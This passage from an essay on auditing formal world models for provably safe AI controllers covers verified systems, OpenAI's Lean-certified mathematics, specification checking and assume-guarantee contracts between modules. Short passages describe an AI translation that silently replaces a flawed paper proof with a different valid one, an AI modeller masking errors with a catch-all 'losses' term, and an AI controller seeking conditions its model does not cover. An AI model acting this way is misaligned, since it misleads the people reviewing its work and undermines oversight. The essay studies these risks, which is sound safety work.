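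seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list of assumptions makes trust much easier, because people have to examine only a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is true of the boot code. "The hardware is correct" is also a short assumption, but nobody can confirm it by reading it. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by measuring how long a processor's operations take. seL4's proof of confidentiality did not cover timing leaks because the formal model had no variable for timing, just as the first battery model had none for heat.

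*Verified iptables Firewall Analysis and Verification* has a trusted base that looks small. Its results about Linux firewalls depend only on Isabelle's kernel and a formal description of how the firewall behaves. That description is itself a small world model, which people still have to compare with real firewalls.

This approach can still work very well. Fisher and colleagues report on a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, to protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them, including a small quadcopter that they could take over in flight. Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved, among other things, that it ignores any message without valid credentials. Given all the source code and another six weeks, the attackers could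 not break in. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, so the test supports the proofs only within their stated assumptions.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers at once. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, where, for example, a program might assume that a packet never arrives twice. A few were in the specifications and the verification tools.

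This is good news for an auditor, who now knows where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for the thin layer where they had found the bugs, and it caught most of them. But that layer was small compared with the rest of each system. A world model describes what lies outside the proved system, so nearly all of it belongs to the part where they found the bugs.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

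Last autumn, mathematicians got some experience of machines writing faster than experts can read. In August 2026, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every result. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who trusts Lean has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The small-checker argument holds here, but a person must still judge whether each formal statement matches the conjecture it is supposed to express.

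On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. For the rest, readers had to follow the whole argument themselves.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's claim that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos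 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

A proof checker catches sign errors, but OpenAI unfortunately did not wait for the formal versions. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, as saying that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

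Progress since then has been slow. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed an interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim about the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim said the result had made his own work easier, but nobody had finished checking the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI also has an unreleased 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

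In September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The result came as a paper for people to read and Lean code for a machine to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they did not contain the same proof.

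One of their examples concerns a bound on the solution of an equation with input *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value that *F*, or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, ever reaches, and *N*⁻¹*F* for the solution. The paper and the Lean code then give, respectively,

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄  and  ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The result proved in the code is weaker than the paper's because it requires control of one more derivative of the input. This difference comes from a different method of proof, and there are similar differences between the code and the paper elsewhere.

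Bastounis and colleagues show how easily this happens with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a proof that relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the argument on paper was still wrong.

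They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. This limits methods that must work for every possible text, but a person can still check a particular translation, as they did.

None of this suggests that OpenAI's theorem is false. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does describe a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. A mismatch in the intermediate steps of a theorem's proof does little harm as long as the final statement is right, because people can ignore those steps, but an auditor of a world model can't. If an AI system writes the model in formal language and explains it in English, engineers who read only the English may approve a cooling law that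 the proof never uses.

### Who knows whether the statement is right?

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) names the task of turning what people want into specifications that a machine can check. He argues that the task is difficult because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Programmers can test code against a specification, but they have nothing similar to test the specification against.

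Machines can still help by trying a specification on examples. Lahiri measures whether a specification is sound, meaning that it accepts every correct output in a set of tests, and how complete it is, meaning how many deliberately corrupted outputs it rejects. His example is a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. An AI-written specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong".

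For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the specification accepts the right answer, which is 2, 3. It should reject the answer if we add a 5, drop the 3, or return an empty list, but it rejects only the first of these, so it scores one out of three. It doesn't require everything the lists share to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this. The last section showed that people read formal statements badly, and here an automatic test caught an error that experts had missed.

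Another system, TiCoder, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which answer is right, so the user never sees a formula. Lahiri reports that, in a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged rose from 40% to 84%.

This method could help an engineer choose between the last section's two models of a pair of wired batteries without reading either formula. A machine could find a case on which the models disagree, such as one battery in a cupboard and the other in a garage, and ask the engineer whether the two would always be equally warm. But the method needs candidate models that disagree, so if every candidate leaves out heat, the machine has no basis for asking about it.

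### A world model is mostly axioms

Everything Flyspeck proved follows from a few axioms of logic and mathematics, so people have very little to take on trust. A world model consists largely of claims, such as the battery's cooling rate, that don't follow from anything more basic in the text. In a proof, these claims would be axioms, which an auditor has to read.

However, anyone with the right instrument can check some claims in a world model, such as how hot a battery gets. Lahiri's specifications can't be checked this way because they describe what the user wants, which only the user knows. The table sorts some claims from the battery model by what could establish them.

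| Claim | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| With the cut-off, the charge stays between 1 and 9 kWh | Derivable | The charge law |
| At steady power *u* and cooling rate *k*, the cells settle 0.8*u*²/*k* degrees above the air | Derivable | The temperature law |
| An hour at 5 kW adds 20 degrees, before cooling | Testable | Measurements on real cells |
| The air passes 36 °C on one day in a thousand | Testable, for the past | Weather records |
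| No household has a cooling rate below 0.3 | Judgement, with some data | A survey, and a guess about homes nobody surveyed |
| Cells become dangerous above 60 °C | Judgement, with some data | Laboratory tests, and a choice of safety margin |
| Nothing outside the model heats the cells | Judgement | The experience of people who know batteries |

Claims can move between these groups. A physicist could derive the *u*² in the temperature law from the laws of electricity, which would turn part of a measurement into a theorem. The weather claim becomes a matter of judgement once someone applies it to the next twenty summers. In a model that included how people behave, much more would be a matter of judgement.

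Machines can check nearly all of the first group, which could be a large part of the text. Much of the code in a climate model, for example, only solves equations, and a checker could verify that it solves them accurately. Nobody knows the real share, but if three quarters of a 10-million-line model were of this kind, reading the rest once would take 12,500 hours, compared with 50,000 for the whole model.

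Machines can also reduce how much an auditor has to read by identifying what a particular proof uses. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, and a checker for world models could list every claim about the world on which a certificate depends. For the certificate about the limits on the battery's charge, the list would contain the charge law but not the temperature law, so an auditor could skip the temperature law. The list helps auditors find wrong claims, but it can't include a claim that nobody wrote.

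### What automatic checks would catch in the battery model

Programmers have long used types to stop one kind of thing from being used in place of another. A type checker would reject a formula that used a temperature where a charge belongs, but it would accept one that used the outdoor temperature instead of the air temperature in a loft cupboard, because both are temperatures, even though the cupboard can be far hotter than the air outside.

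A check on units goes further, and it would find an error in the battery model from Section 1. The law for the new charge is *s* + *u*, which adds kilowatt-hours to kilowatts. The correct term is *u* multiplied by one hour. This has the same numerical value, so the error has no effect when the model runs in one-hour steps, but in fifteen-minute steps the model would add an hour's worth of charge every quarter of an hour. A units check would not catch a wrong number, however. If a modeller typed 0.08 instead of 0.8 in the temperature law, full power would warm the cells by 2 degrees an hour instead of 20, and all the units would still be right.

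Consistency matters because anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine could prove every system safe in an inconsistent model. A modeller can easily introduce a contradiction when defining a credal set. Suppose one source puts the cooling rate at 0.3 or more, another puts it at 0.2 or less, and the modeller requires both. No rate satisfies both, so the credal set is empty, and any guarantee about all its members holds because there is no member to violate it. A checker can guard against this by requiring at least one concrete member of the set before it accepts any certificate. This check would not detect a set that was merely too narrow. If both sources had surveyed only houses with garages, they might agree on a range from 0.6 to 0.8, and the guarantee would not cover the tight cupboards.

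A machine can use conservation laws to check the model against physics without new data. Energy that goes in must come out or stay inside. The first battery model passes this check because 5 kWh goes in and the charge rises by 5 kWh. The check therefore does not detect errors like the model's omission of heat.

The improved model fails the test. If the cells weigh 80 kilograms and each kilogram takes about 1 kilojoule to warm by one degree, warming them by 20 degrees takes 1,600 kilojoules, or 0.44 kWh. In the model this energy comes from nowhere, because the charge still rises by the full 5 kWh. Suppose a controller relied on the model's figure for the charge instead of measuring it. After eight hours of switching between 4 and 9 kWh at full power, the model would show 4 kWh, but the real charge would be about 0.4 kWh, well below the level at which the cells are damaged.

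Records from real batteries would reveal the same loss. In held-out prediction, modellers set aside some of their data, build the model from the rest, and compare its predictions with the data they set aside. This test would catch the 0.08 at once if the records included temperatures. If they included only charge, an AI modeller could fix the errors by adding a term called "losses". The predictions would then be accurate and the energy would balance, but the model would not show the lost energy heating anything.

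The data also come from how people have used batteries so far. Records from owners who charge once at night and discharge once in the evening don't show what happens when a controller switches every hour. An AI system searching for profit may go straight to the conditions that the records don't cover.

Age is harder still, because no change in the controller indicates it. As cells get older, their internal resistance rises and they produce more heat. Suppose that all the records come from batteries less than three years old, and that after ten years the 0.8 in the temperature law has become 1.2. The model could pass every check described here, but at 3 kW in the tight cupboard, the old cells would settle 36 degrees above the air instead of 24. They would then pass 60 °C whenever the air passed 24 °C, which is common on summer afternoons in many places. An engineer who had worked with old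 batteries would probably ask about age before reading any of the formulas.

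## Can the model be split so that each expert checks one part?

An engineer who asks about the age of a battery's cells probably knows little about epidemics or electricity markets, so a model that covers all three needs at least three readers. The obvious approach is to divide the model into modules, parts with stated boundaries that people can read and change separately, and to give each module to an expert in its field. Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple's plan in this way, with the model growing through small changes, each "fully understandable by a single human who is an expert in the relevant domain".

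If a model of 10 million lines is split into 1,000 equal modules, each module has 10,000 lines and takes 50 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A specialist could easily take on one module. The information that passes between modules is harder to assign because it doesn't belong to any one specialist's field.

### Contracts between modules

The usual remedy is to give each module a contract, which states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The assumptions are needed because very few modules behave well in all surroundings, so anyone who checks one alone has to assume something about the rest. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) credits this way of checking systems to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who proposed it in 1985.

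Capucci and Myers treat a module as a machine with an internal state *s*. At each step it receives an input *i*, moves to a new state, and shows some output that depends on the state. Write φ for "the state is safe", α for the assumption about inputs and γ for the guarantee about outputs. The module meets its contract if

φ(*s*) and α(*i*) ⇒ φ(next(*s*, *i*))

φ(*s*) ⇒ γ(output(*s*))

The first line means that a safe state stays safe as long as the inputs are as assumed. The second means that the output is as promised whenever the state is safe.

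Take the home battery in its tight cupboard, with the power limited to 3 kW. So far the air around the battery has had a temperature that someone looked up in weather records. In reality the battery also warms the cupboard, so a second module is needed for the cupboard air. Write *T* for the temperature of the cells, *C* for the cupboard air and *H* for the air in the house. At 3 kW, the two laws might be

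*T*(next hour) = *T* + 7.2 − 0.3(*T* − *C*)

*C*(next hour) = *C* + 0.6(*H* − *C*) + 0.1(*T* − *C*)

| Module | Reader | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Battery engineer | Power at most 3 kW, cupboard air at most 36 °C | Cells at most 60 °C |
| Cupboard | Building engineer | House air at most 32 °C, cells at most 60 °C | Cupboard air at most 36 °C |

Both contracts hold. If the cells are at 60 °C and the cupboard air is at 36 °C, the cells will be at 60 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 60 °C an hour later. If the cupboard air is at 36 °C and the house is at 32 °C, the cupboard air will be at 36 − 2.4 + 2.4 = 36 °C an hour later. Lower temperatures and lower power make the contracts easier to satisfy.

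The battery's proof assumes that the cupboard is cool, and the cupboard's proof assumes that the battery is safe. This isn't circular, because each proof uses an assumption about this hour to establish a guarantee for the next. If both temperatures are within their limits this hour, they will be within them next hour too, so as long as both start within their limits, they stay there.

Capucci and Myers state the general rule. When each part meets its contract, the whole meets its own contract if the connections pass two tests:

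- The guarantees of the parts, together with what the whole assumes about the outside, must imply the assumptions of every part.
- The guarantees of the parts must imply the guarantee of the whole.

In this example, the contract for the whole system assumes that the house stays at or below 32 °C and the power at or below 3 kW, and it guarantees that the cells stay at or below 60 °C. A machine can do all of these checks, so the battery engineer never has to read the cupboard law. If the building engineer later corrects that law and the old contract still holds, the battery engineer has nothing to reread, which would help a great deal with a model that changes every day.

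The engineers must still judge whether the numbers are right and whether anything else affects the temperatures. If the household keeps its boiler in the battery cupboard, the second law is wrong. Both engineers could miss this, the battery engineer because he considers the boiler part of the building, and the building engineer because he leaves everything in that cupboard to the battery engineer.

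### Joining models at different levels of detail

The modules also have to describe the same things at different scales. Kolly and Segerie expect something closer to a collection of world models than a single one, with overlapping levels of abstraction. For example, a grid planner wants one figure for a whole city's batteries, while a battery engineer wants the temperature of each cell.

An abstraction joins two such models. It is a rule σ that turns a detailed state into a coarse one, and it has to fit both models:

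σ(next(*s*, *i*)) = next′(σ(*s*), *i*)

where next′ is the law of the coarse model. In other words, running the detailed model for an hour and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse model. (Capucci and Myers also allow σ to translate the inputs.) They show that a certificate for the coarse model then carries over to the detailed one, so nobody has to find a separate proof about every cell.

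However, the proof carries over only as a statement about the summary, which can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a battery has one old cell and one new one. The heating term is 1.0*u*² in the old cell and 0.6*u*² in the new one, so the average temperature follows exactly the law used so far, with 0.8*u*². A proof that the average never passes 60 °C carries over to the detailed model without any error. But at 3 kW in a cupboard at 36 °C, the old cell settles at 66 °C and the new one at 54 °C. The average is 60 °C, so the certificate is valid even though the old cell is dangerous.

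The modeller should have tracked the hottest cell instead. Someone has to know the detail well enough to see that, and also know how users will interpret the coarse model.

### When stable parts make an unstable whole

For a power grid, staying within fixed limits is only part of what people want. They also want disturbances to die away. Engineers often prove this by Lyapunov's method, which *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes as assigning to the system an energy-like quantity that measures how far it is from the desired states. If that quantity keeps falling, the system is returning to normal, and nobody has to solve its equations to know it. For a module that receives disturbances from outside, Capucci and Myers use a condition of the form

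rate of change of *V* ≤ α(*a*) − κ(*V*)

Here *V* is the energy-like quantity, κ(*V*) is the rate at which it decreases on its own, and α(*a*) is the most that a disturbance *a* can add.

Stable modules can become unstable when people connect them. Suppose that two neighbouring regions each have a controller that halves the region's surplus of electricity every hour, and that a surplus in one region also causes a surplus in the other, *c* times as large. If *x* and *y* are the two surpluses,

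*x*(next hour) = 0.5*x* + *cy*

*y*(next hour) = 0.5*y* + *cx*

so every hour the total, *x* + *y*, is multiplied by 0.5 + *c*. With *c* = 0.3 it shrinks by 20% an hour. With *c* = 0.6 it grows by 10% an hour, even though each controller, tested alone, works perfectly.

The new result in Capucci and Myers's paper is a way of composing such proofs while keeping account of the connections. Each connection comes with a "slack", which limits how much energy the modules can feed back into one another. The slacks add up as people connect more modules, and the proof for the whole succeeds only if some of the natural draining is left over. In the example, each region drains half its surplus an hour. A connection of 0.3 leaves 0.2 to spare, while one of 0.6 uses up more than there is. (Capucci and Myers work in continuous time. The hourly steps just keep the arithmetic short.)

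This partly answers a question Dalrymple listed in the appendix to his 2024 thesis, which was whether people could construct a safety proof for a whole system from safety proofs of its components. ARIA supported both researchers. They focus on the algebra in their paper and leave practical implementation and specifications more complicated than "the state stays safe" to later work.

The method is useful for an audit because it forces somebody to write down *c*. But *c* is a claim about the world, and an expert who studies only one region cannot measure it.

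A similar problem arises when modules involve probabilities. Capucci and Myers treat two such modules as independent if they run side by side without a connection. If each of two independent safeguards fails on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if a lockdown keeps the maintenance staff of both at home, the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000. A modeller can represent the lockdown as a third module connected to both safeguards, but only if someone thinks of it.

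### CatColab and AlgebraicJulia

Splitting the model among experts requires a language in which a battery engineer, an epidemiologist and a grid planner can each write modules that fit together. In *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) judged that existing languages for "digital twins", which are computer models of particular real systems, could not adequately express probabilistic models or track their versions, let alone hold proofs about AI controllers. He hoped that category theory, which studies how things compose, would do for modelling what the mathematics of relations did for databases in the 1970s.

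When a reader doubted that existing proof methods could cope with such a large model, Dalrymple agreed that they would scale badly. He thought AI systems would have to guide the search for proofs, and that the search would depend on a good framework for composing world models. He considered that framework the hard part and wanted people to work on it first.

The programme is still betting on this approach. Ammann points out that electronic circuits, Petri nets (a notation for processes that share resources) and several other modelling languages are diagrams in the sense of category theory, so she expects a single foundation to support them all.

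The two best-known tools come from the Topos Institute, which specialises in applied category theory, and its collaborators. One, AlgebraicJulia, is a family of packages for the Julia programming language. According to the institute's *Collaborative modelling*, it is adapting AlgebraicJulia for systems engineering with the American standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, to show that the software can support shared decisions across several complex systems.

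CatColab is a website where people build formal models together, often by drawing diagrams. Topos Institute's *CatColab* describes the aim as letting anyone "from citizen to scientist" contribute a piece of understanding in a language they find comfortable, such as plain English, a flowchart or a system of differential equations, and having the software combine the pieces as automatically as it can. An audit by many experts would need something very close to this.

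CatColab has made some progress towards this. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described it as an early alpha, a first rough version. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced that people could now join models in all of its modelling languages by sharing variables. The latest addition was stock-flow diagrams, in which boxes hold amounts of something and arrows move it between them. An epidemiologist might draw people moving from "healthy" to "infected" to "recovered", and a hospital planner might draw them moving from "infected" to "in hospital" to "discharged". Both diagrams have the box "infected", so the software can join them there. Cuffaro's *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (2026) described work to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a package for physics equations such as those for heat and fluids.

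Sharing a variable is simpler than agreeing on a contract, but it doesn't specify the range of values each model can handle. It also relies on both modellers defining the variable the same way. If the epidemiologist counts everyone who carries the virus and the planner counts only confirmed cases, the diagrams will still join without an error, and the combined model will greatly overestimate how many beds the hospital needs.

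How much these tools help a reader is still unclear. In *Why build a categorical model?*, a talk given after a workshop on formal modelling in global health, Hosgood (2026) argued that building a formal categorical model is useful but complex, and that the right tools make it considerably easier. He also asked how such models can help people understand science outside their own expertise, and what people mean when they say the models "make assumptions explicit". An audit divided among experts depends on good answers to both questions.

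### A lockdown and a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of two fields that need to be connected: a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

Grid operators plan for tomorrow's demand using a forecast, *F*. As AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* explains, they keep backup power plants running at part of their capacity, ready to make up for sudden changes. If the forecast is 40 gigawatts (GW) and the grid can absorb an error of 2 GW either way, the grid module's contract assumes that actual demand, *D*, is within 5% of the forecast, and guarantees that supply will match demand.

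Now suppose that an epidemiologist has written a module that predicts lockdowns, and that whoever wrote the demand module has connected the two and estimated that a lockdown shifts demand by up to 15%. The demand module can no longer promise anything better than 15%. To join it to the grid module, the machine would have to prove that

|*D* − *F*| ≤ 0.15*F* ⇒ |*D* − *F*| ≤ 0.05*F*

This is false, and a solver can give a counterexample with a forecast of 40 GW and a demand of 34 GW. The solver can therefore show that the two contracts conflict without anyone having to understand both epidemics and power grids.

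People can then decide, for example, to arrange for 6 GW of flexibility instead of 2, or to make the forecast respond to the announcement of a lockdown. They could also limit the guarantee to ordinary days and have human operators take over on the others.

If nobody has noticed that lockdowns affect electricity demand, the audit misses the problem. The author of the demand module has ten years of records with no epidemic in them, in which the forecast was never wrong by more than 4%, and so sets the module's maximum error at 4%. That is within the 5% limit, so the contracts fit and the machine accepts them. The epidemiologist reads the epidemic module, which correctly predicts infections and lockdowns but doesn't mention electricity. The grid engineer reads the grid module, which is also correct. Each expert has approved a module that is consistent with everything they know, and every proof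 is valid. But on the first day of the lockdown, demand is 6 GW below the forecast, and the grid can absorb a difference of only 2 GW.

This is a plausible mistake. AI Frontiers notes that forecasts of total demand still depend heavily on historical patterns and on human judgement about events such as major sports broadcasts and unusual weather.

The contract helps auditors by stating the 5% in a single line, when it might otherwise be implicit in thousands of lines of code. A sceptic can then ask what would have to happen for that line to be false, and anyone who remembers 2020 could answer. Dalrymple's thesis also calls for software that monitors incoming data while a system is running, especially data that bear on the claims used in its safety proof. A monitor would detect the error on the first morning and could hand over to a backup controller. That may be soon enough for a grid with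 some margin, but it would be too late for a harm that is quick and permanent.

### Who looks for the missing links?

A model with 1,000 modules has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs of modules that might affect each other. Spending ten minutes on each pair would take 83,250 hours, or about 52 person-years, which is more than the 31 person-years it would take to read every line of the model. Most pairs would take only seconds, but some harms involve three modules at once, such as a lockdown that coincides with a storm and a broken power line. There are about 166 million sets of three.

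Grouping the modules would greatly reduce the work. Suppose people sort them into groups of ten, then sort those groups into ten larger groups of ten. Counting the whole model as a group, that gives 111 groups with ten members each. Each group has 45 pairs to compare, so there are 4,995 comparisons in all, a hundredth of the original number. At ten minutes each, one person could finish in about six months.

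This works only if people can spot links between distant modules when they compare whole groups. Somebody comparing "epidemics" with "energy" would probably think of how lockdowns affect demand, but might not think of battery inspectors having to stay at home, which leaves faulty batteries in people's cupboards for another year.

### Does the world come apart at the joints?

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave the classic reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds each watch as a single unit, which falls to pieces whenever he has to put it down unfinished. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If each has a 1% chance of being interrupted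 whenever he adds a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argued that evolution and other processes that build complex things favour the second method, and that most complex systems around us therefore consist of parts within parts.

He called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through a few totals or averages. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. To predict what happens between rooms, one needs only the average temperature of each.

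If the world is like this, short contracts are enough. A grid planner doesn't need to know what each of a million households is doing. If each household's demand typically differs from its expected value by 50%, and households vary independently, total demand typically differs from its expected value by only 0.05%.

Simon saw a weakness in his own argument, which is that people may largely fail to notice or understand any important complex systems that are not built this way. This should worry an auditor, because the examples that suggest the world can be separated into parts may come from systems where people have already done this.

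In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), the philosophers of science Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that tracing a climate model's successes and failures to particular modules is extremely difficult or even impossible. A climate model has separate modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and so on, but modellers adjust them until the whole model fits the observations, and an adjustment in one module can make up for an error in another. Each new module also has to work with those already there, so old choices become hard to undo. Lenhard and Winsberg call the result "fuzzy modularity".

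This can happen with the home battery. Suppose the true heating term is 0.8*u*² and the true cooling rate is 0.5, but the model has 1.2*u*² in one module and 0.75 in another. At a steady 3 kW, the model has the cells settling 1.2 × 9 ÷ 0.75 = 14.4 degrees above the air, which is also where the real cells settle, since 0.8 × 9 ÷ 0.5 = 14.4. Records of settled temperatures therefore match the model even though both modules are wrong.

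An expert on cooling now corrects 0.75 to 0.5. The prediction rises to 21.6 degrees, and the whole model fits the records worse than before, so a colleague may well undo the correction. If another team then reuses the faulty cooling module with a correct heating term, its model will predict cells 9.6 degrees above the air instead of the true 14.4.

Simon was writing about how the world is organised, and Lenhard and Winsberg about how people build models of it. Both could be right, because a model can be hard to separate into parts even if the world it describes divides neatly.

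A well-divided model probably differs from a tangled one mainly in whether people can test each module separately. An engineer can measure the cooling rate by heating a battery, switching it off and watching the temperature fall, which would expose the 0.75 at once. Climate modellers often can't do anything similar for clouds, because a cloud module stands for processes too small for the model to represent directly, and the right setting depends partly on the rest of the model. The managers of a world model could therefore forbid adjustments that nobody can justify from evidence about the module itself, but they would have to accept a worse fit to the overall data, at least for a while.

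A contract also only has to give limits, such as a cooling rate of at least 0.3, whereas a climate model has to predict what will happen. The need to predict can tempt modelers to let errors cancel. Each limit in a contract has to be true by itself, and wide limits are easier to defend without reference to other modules.

The speed and strength of the connections matter too. Heat leaks slowly between Simon's rooms, but a government can change every household's behaviour overnight. The lockdown affects the grid through a single total, as Simon would expect, but it moves all the households in the same direction at once, so their deviations no longer cancel.

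An AI controller can also create new connections. If one controller runs a million home batteries and switches them all from idle to 3 kW when the price peaks, the sudden change is 3 GW, more than the 2 GW the grid in the example can absorb. Before the controller was in use, it was reasonable to treat those households as independent, so an expert who judged the division of the model from past experience would have approved it.

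On these grounds, batteries, buildings and much of a power grid look like good candidates for division, because people designed them in parts and can test the parts. Economies, ecosystems and public opinion look like much worse candidates, since their connections are fast, strong and hard to measure one at a time.

### Could wide ranges cover the links that nobody modelled?

Modellers can address the problem of missing links without finding them by deliberately making the credal set wide, because the guarantee already has to hold for every member of the set. If the grid module allows demand to differ from the forecast by up to 20% on any day and for any reason, the proof covers the lockdown even if nobody has thought about epidemics. It also covers strikes, royal weddings and anything else that keeps demand within that range.

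A 20% error on a 40 GW forecast is 8 GW, so the operator would need four times as much flexibility as before, every day, to prepare for something that might happen once in decades.

The modellers could instead allow large shifts in demand but limit how often they occur. If the credal set permits a shift that the grid can't absorb on up to one day in a hundred, nobody can prove that the probability of a blackout on a given day is below one in a hundred. Even the best guarantee would then allow three or four blackouts a year, which no grid operator would accept. To use one day in 10,000 instead, somebody would have to justify the lower figure by considering what could shift demand, including the links missing from the model.

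Wide ranges also accumulate. If ten modules form a chain and each can increase whatever it receives by up to 10% more than expected, the upper limit on the final output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the expected value. That range is too wide for most purposes, even though each expert added a sensible margin.

The lockdown is a favourable case because the model already included demand, so modellers could widen its range without knowing why it might change. They can't do that for a variable the model leaves out, such as temperature in the first battery model.

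Dalrymple thinks sound limits can be proved even for very complicated models, but that they might not be tight enough to justify using a particular AI system, in which case it would not be deployed. But part of his thesis is that a system's safety makes no difference unless people will accept the system in place of less safe alternatives. An operator choosing between a certified controller that needs 8 GW in reserve and an uncertified one that needs 2 GW may well choose the uncertified one.

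## How well does shared review work in large software projects?

When hundreds of experts share a model, somebody has to keep track of who has read which part and what has changed since. Large software projects have had this problem for decades, and davidad's plan borrows much of their solution. He also cited Google as an example of people jointly reviewing an enormous formal text. Researchers and Google itself had already published enough about the company's review process to check his claim.

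### Patches and the record of who read them

Davidad's model would grow through small changes called patches. One expert could understand each patch, and people would review it as a unit. Kolly and Segerie compare the software that would manage the patches to Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, and to Wikipedia's system for reviewing edits. The software would store each person's approval or disapproval and log the discussion. People could also copy the model and develop it in a different direction.

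The record that davidad describes would include two things that software projects don't usually write down: where people defer to one another, and where they agree to disagree. Suppose a patch changes the heating term in the home battery's temperature law from 0.8 to a range of 0.8 to 1.2, to allow for old cells. The record might look like this:

| Person | Entry |
|---|---|
| First battery engineer | Has read the patch and approves |
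| Second battery engineer | Has read the patch and disagrees, because very old cells could reach 1.5 |
| Building engineer | Defers to the first battery engineer |
| Grid planner | Defers to the building engineer |

A simple count would show three people in favour and one against, but only one of the three has read the patch. A program can trace who deferred to whom and report this. It can also find loops, where reviewers defer to each other. In the last section, a battery engineer and a building engineer each left the contents of a cupboard to the other, and both missed the boiler. If each had recorded that deferral, a program could have shown them immediately that nobody was responsible for the cupboard.

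A credal set can accommodate the disagreement by letting the proof cover every value from 0.8 to 1.5. At 3 kW in the tight cupboard, this raises the worst case from 36 to 45 degrees above the air temperature. The objection makes the guarantee more restrictive for everyone, even if the second engineer is wrong. Anyone who would profit from a more permissive controller therefore has a reason to keep doubters from reviewing the model.

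Small patches can also have large effects. Suppose a patch changes one line, so that *T* stands for the average temperature of the cells instead of the temperature of the hottest one. Every formula that contains *T*, including the specification, still looks the same, but a proof that *T* stays below 60 °C no longer shows that the hottest cell does. davidad anticipated part of this problem. He would keep people's preferences in a separate version-control system, and they would need updating whenever the underlying model changed.

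If somebody approved a formula when *T* meant the temperature of the hottest cell, that approval should lapse when the definition of *T* changes. For a term as common as temperature, one patch could cancel thousands of approvals, and reviewers would have to reread all those formulas or show that the change doesn't affect them.

### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023 as a practical route to davidad's architecture, would rely more on incentives than on approvals. It would consist of many small models, each run by people who know the subject and have data about it. For example, a farming cooperative might run a model of its soil, and an insurer might run a model of floods. Models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose whichever predicted best. People could charge for models and data that improved other people's predictions, so anyone who found a mistake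 would have a reason to correct it.

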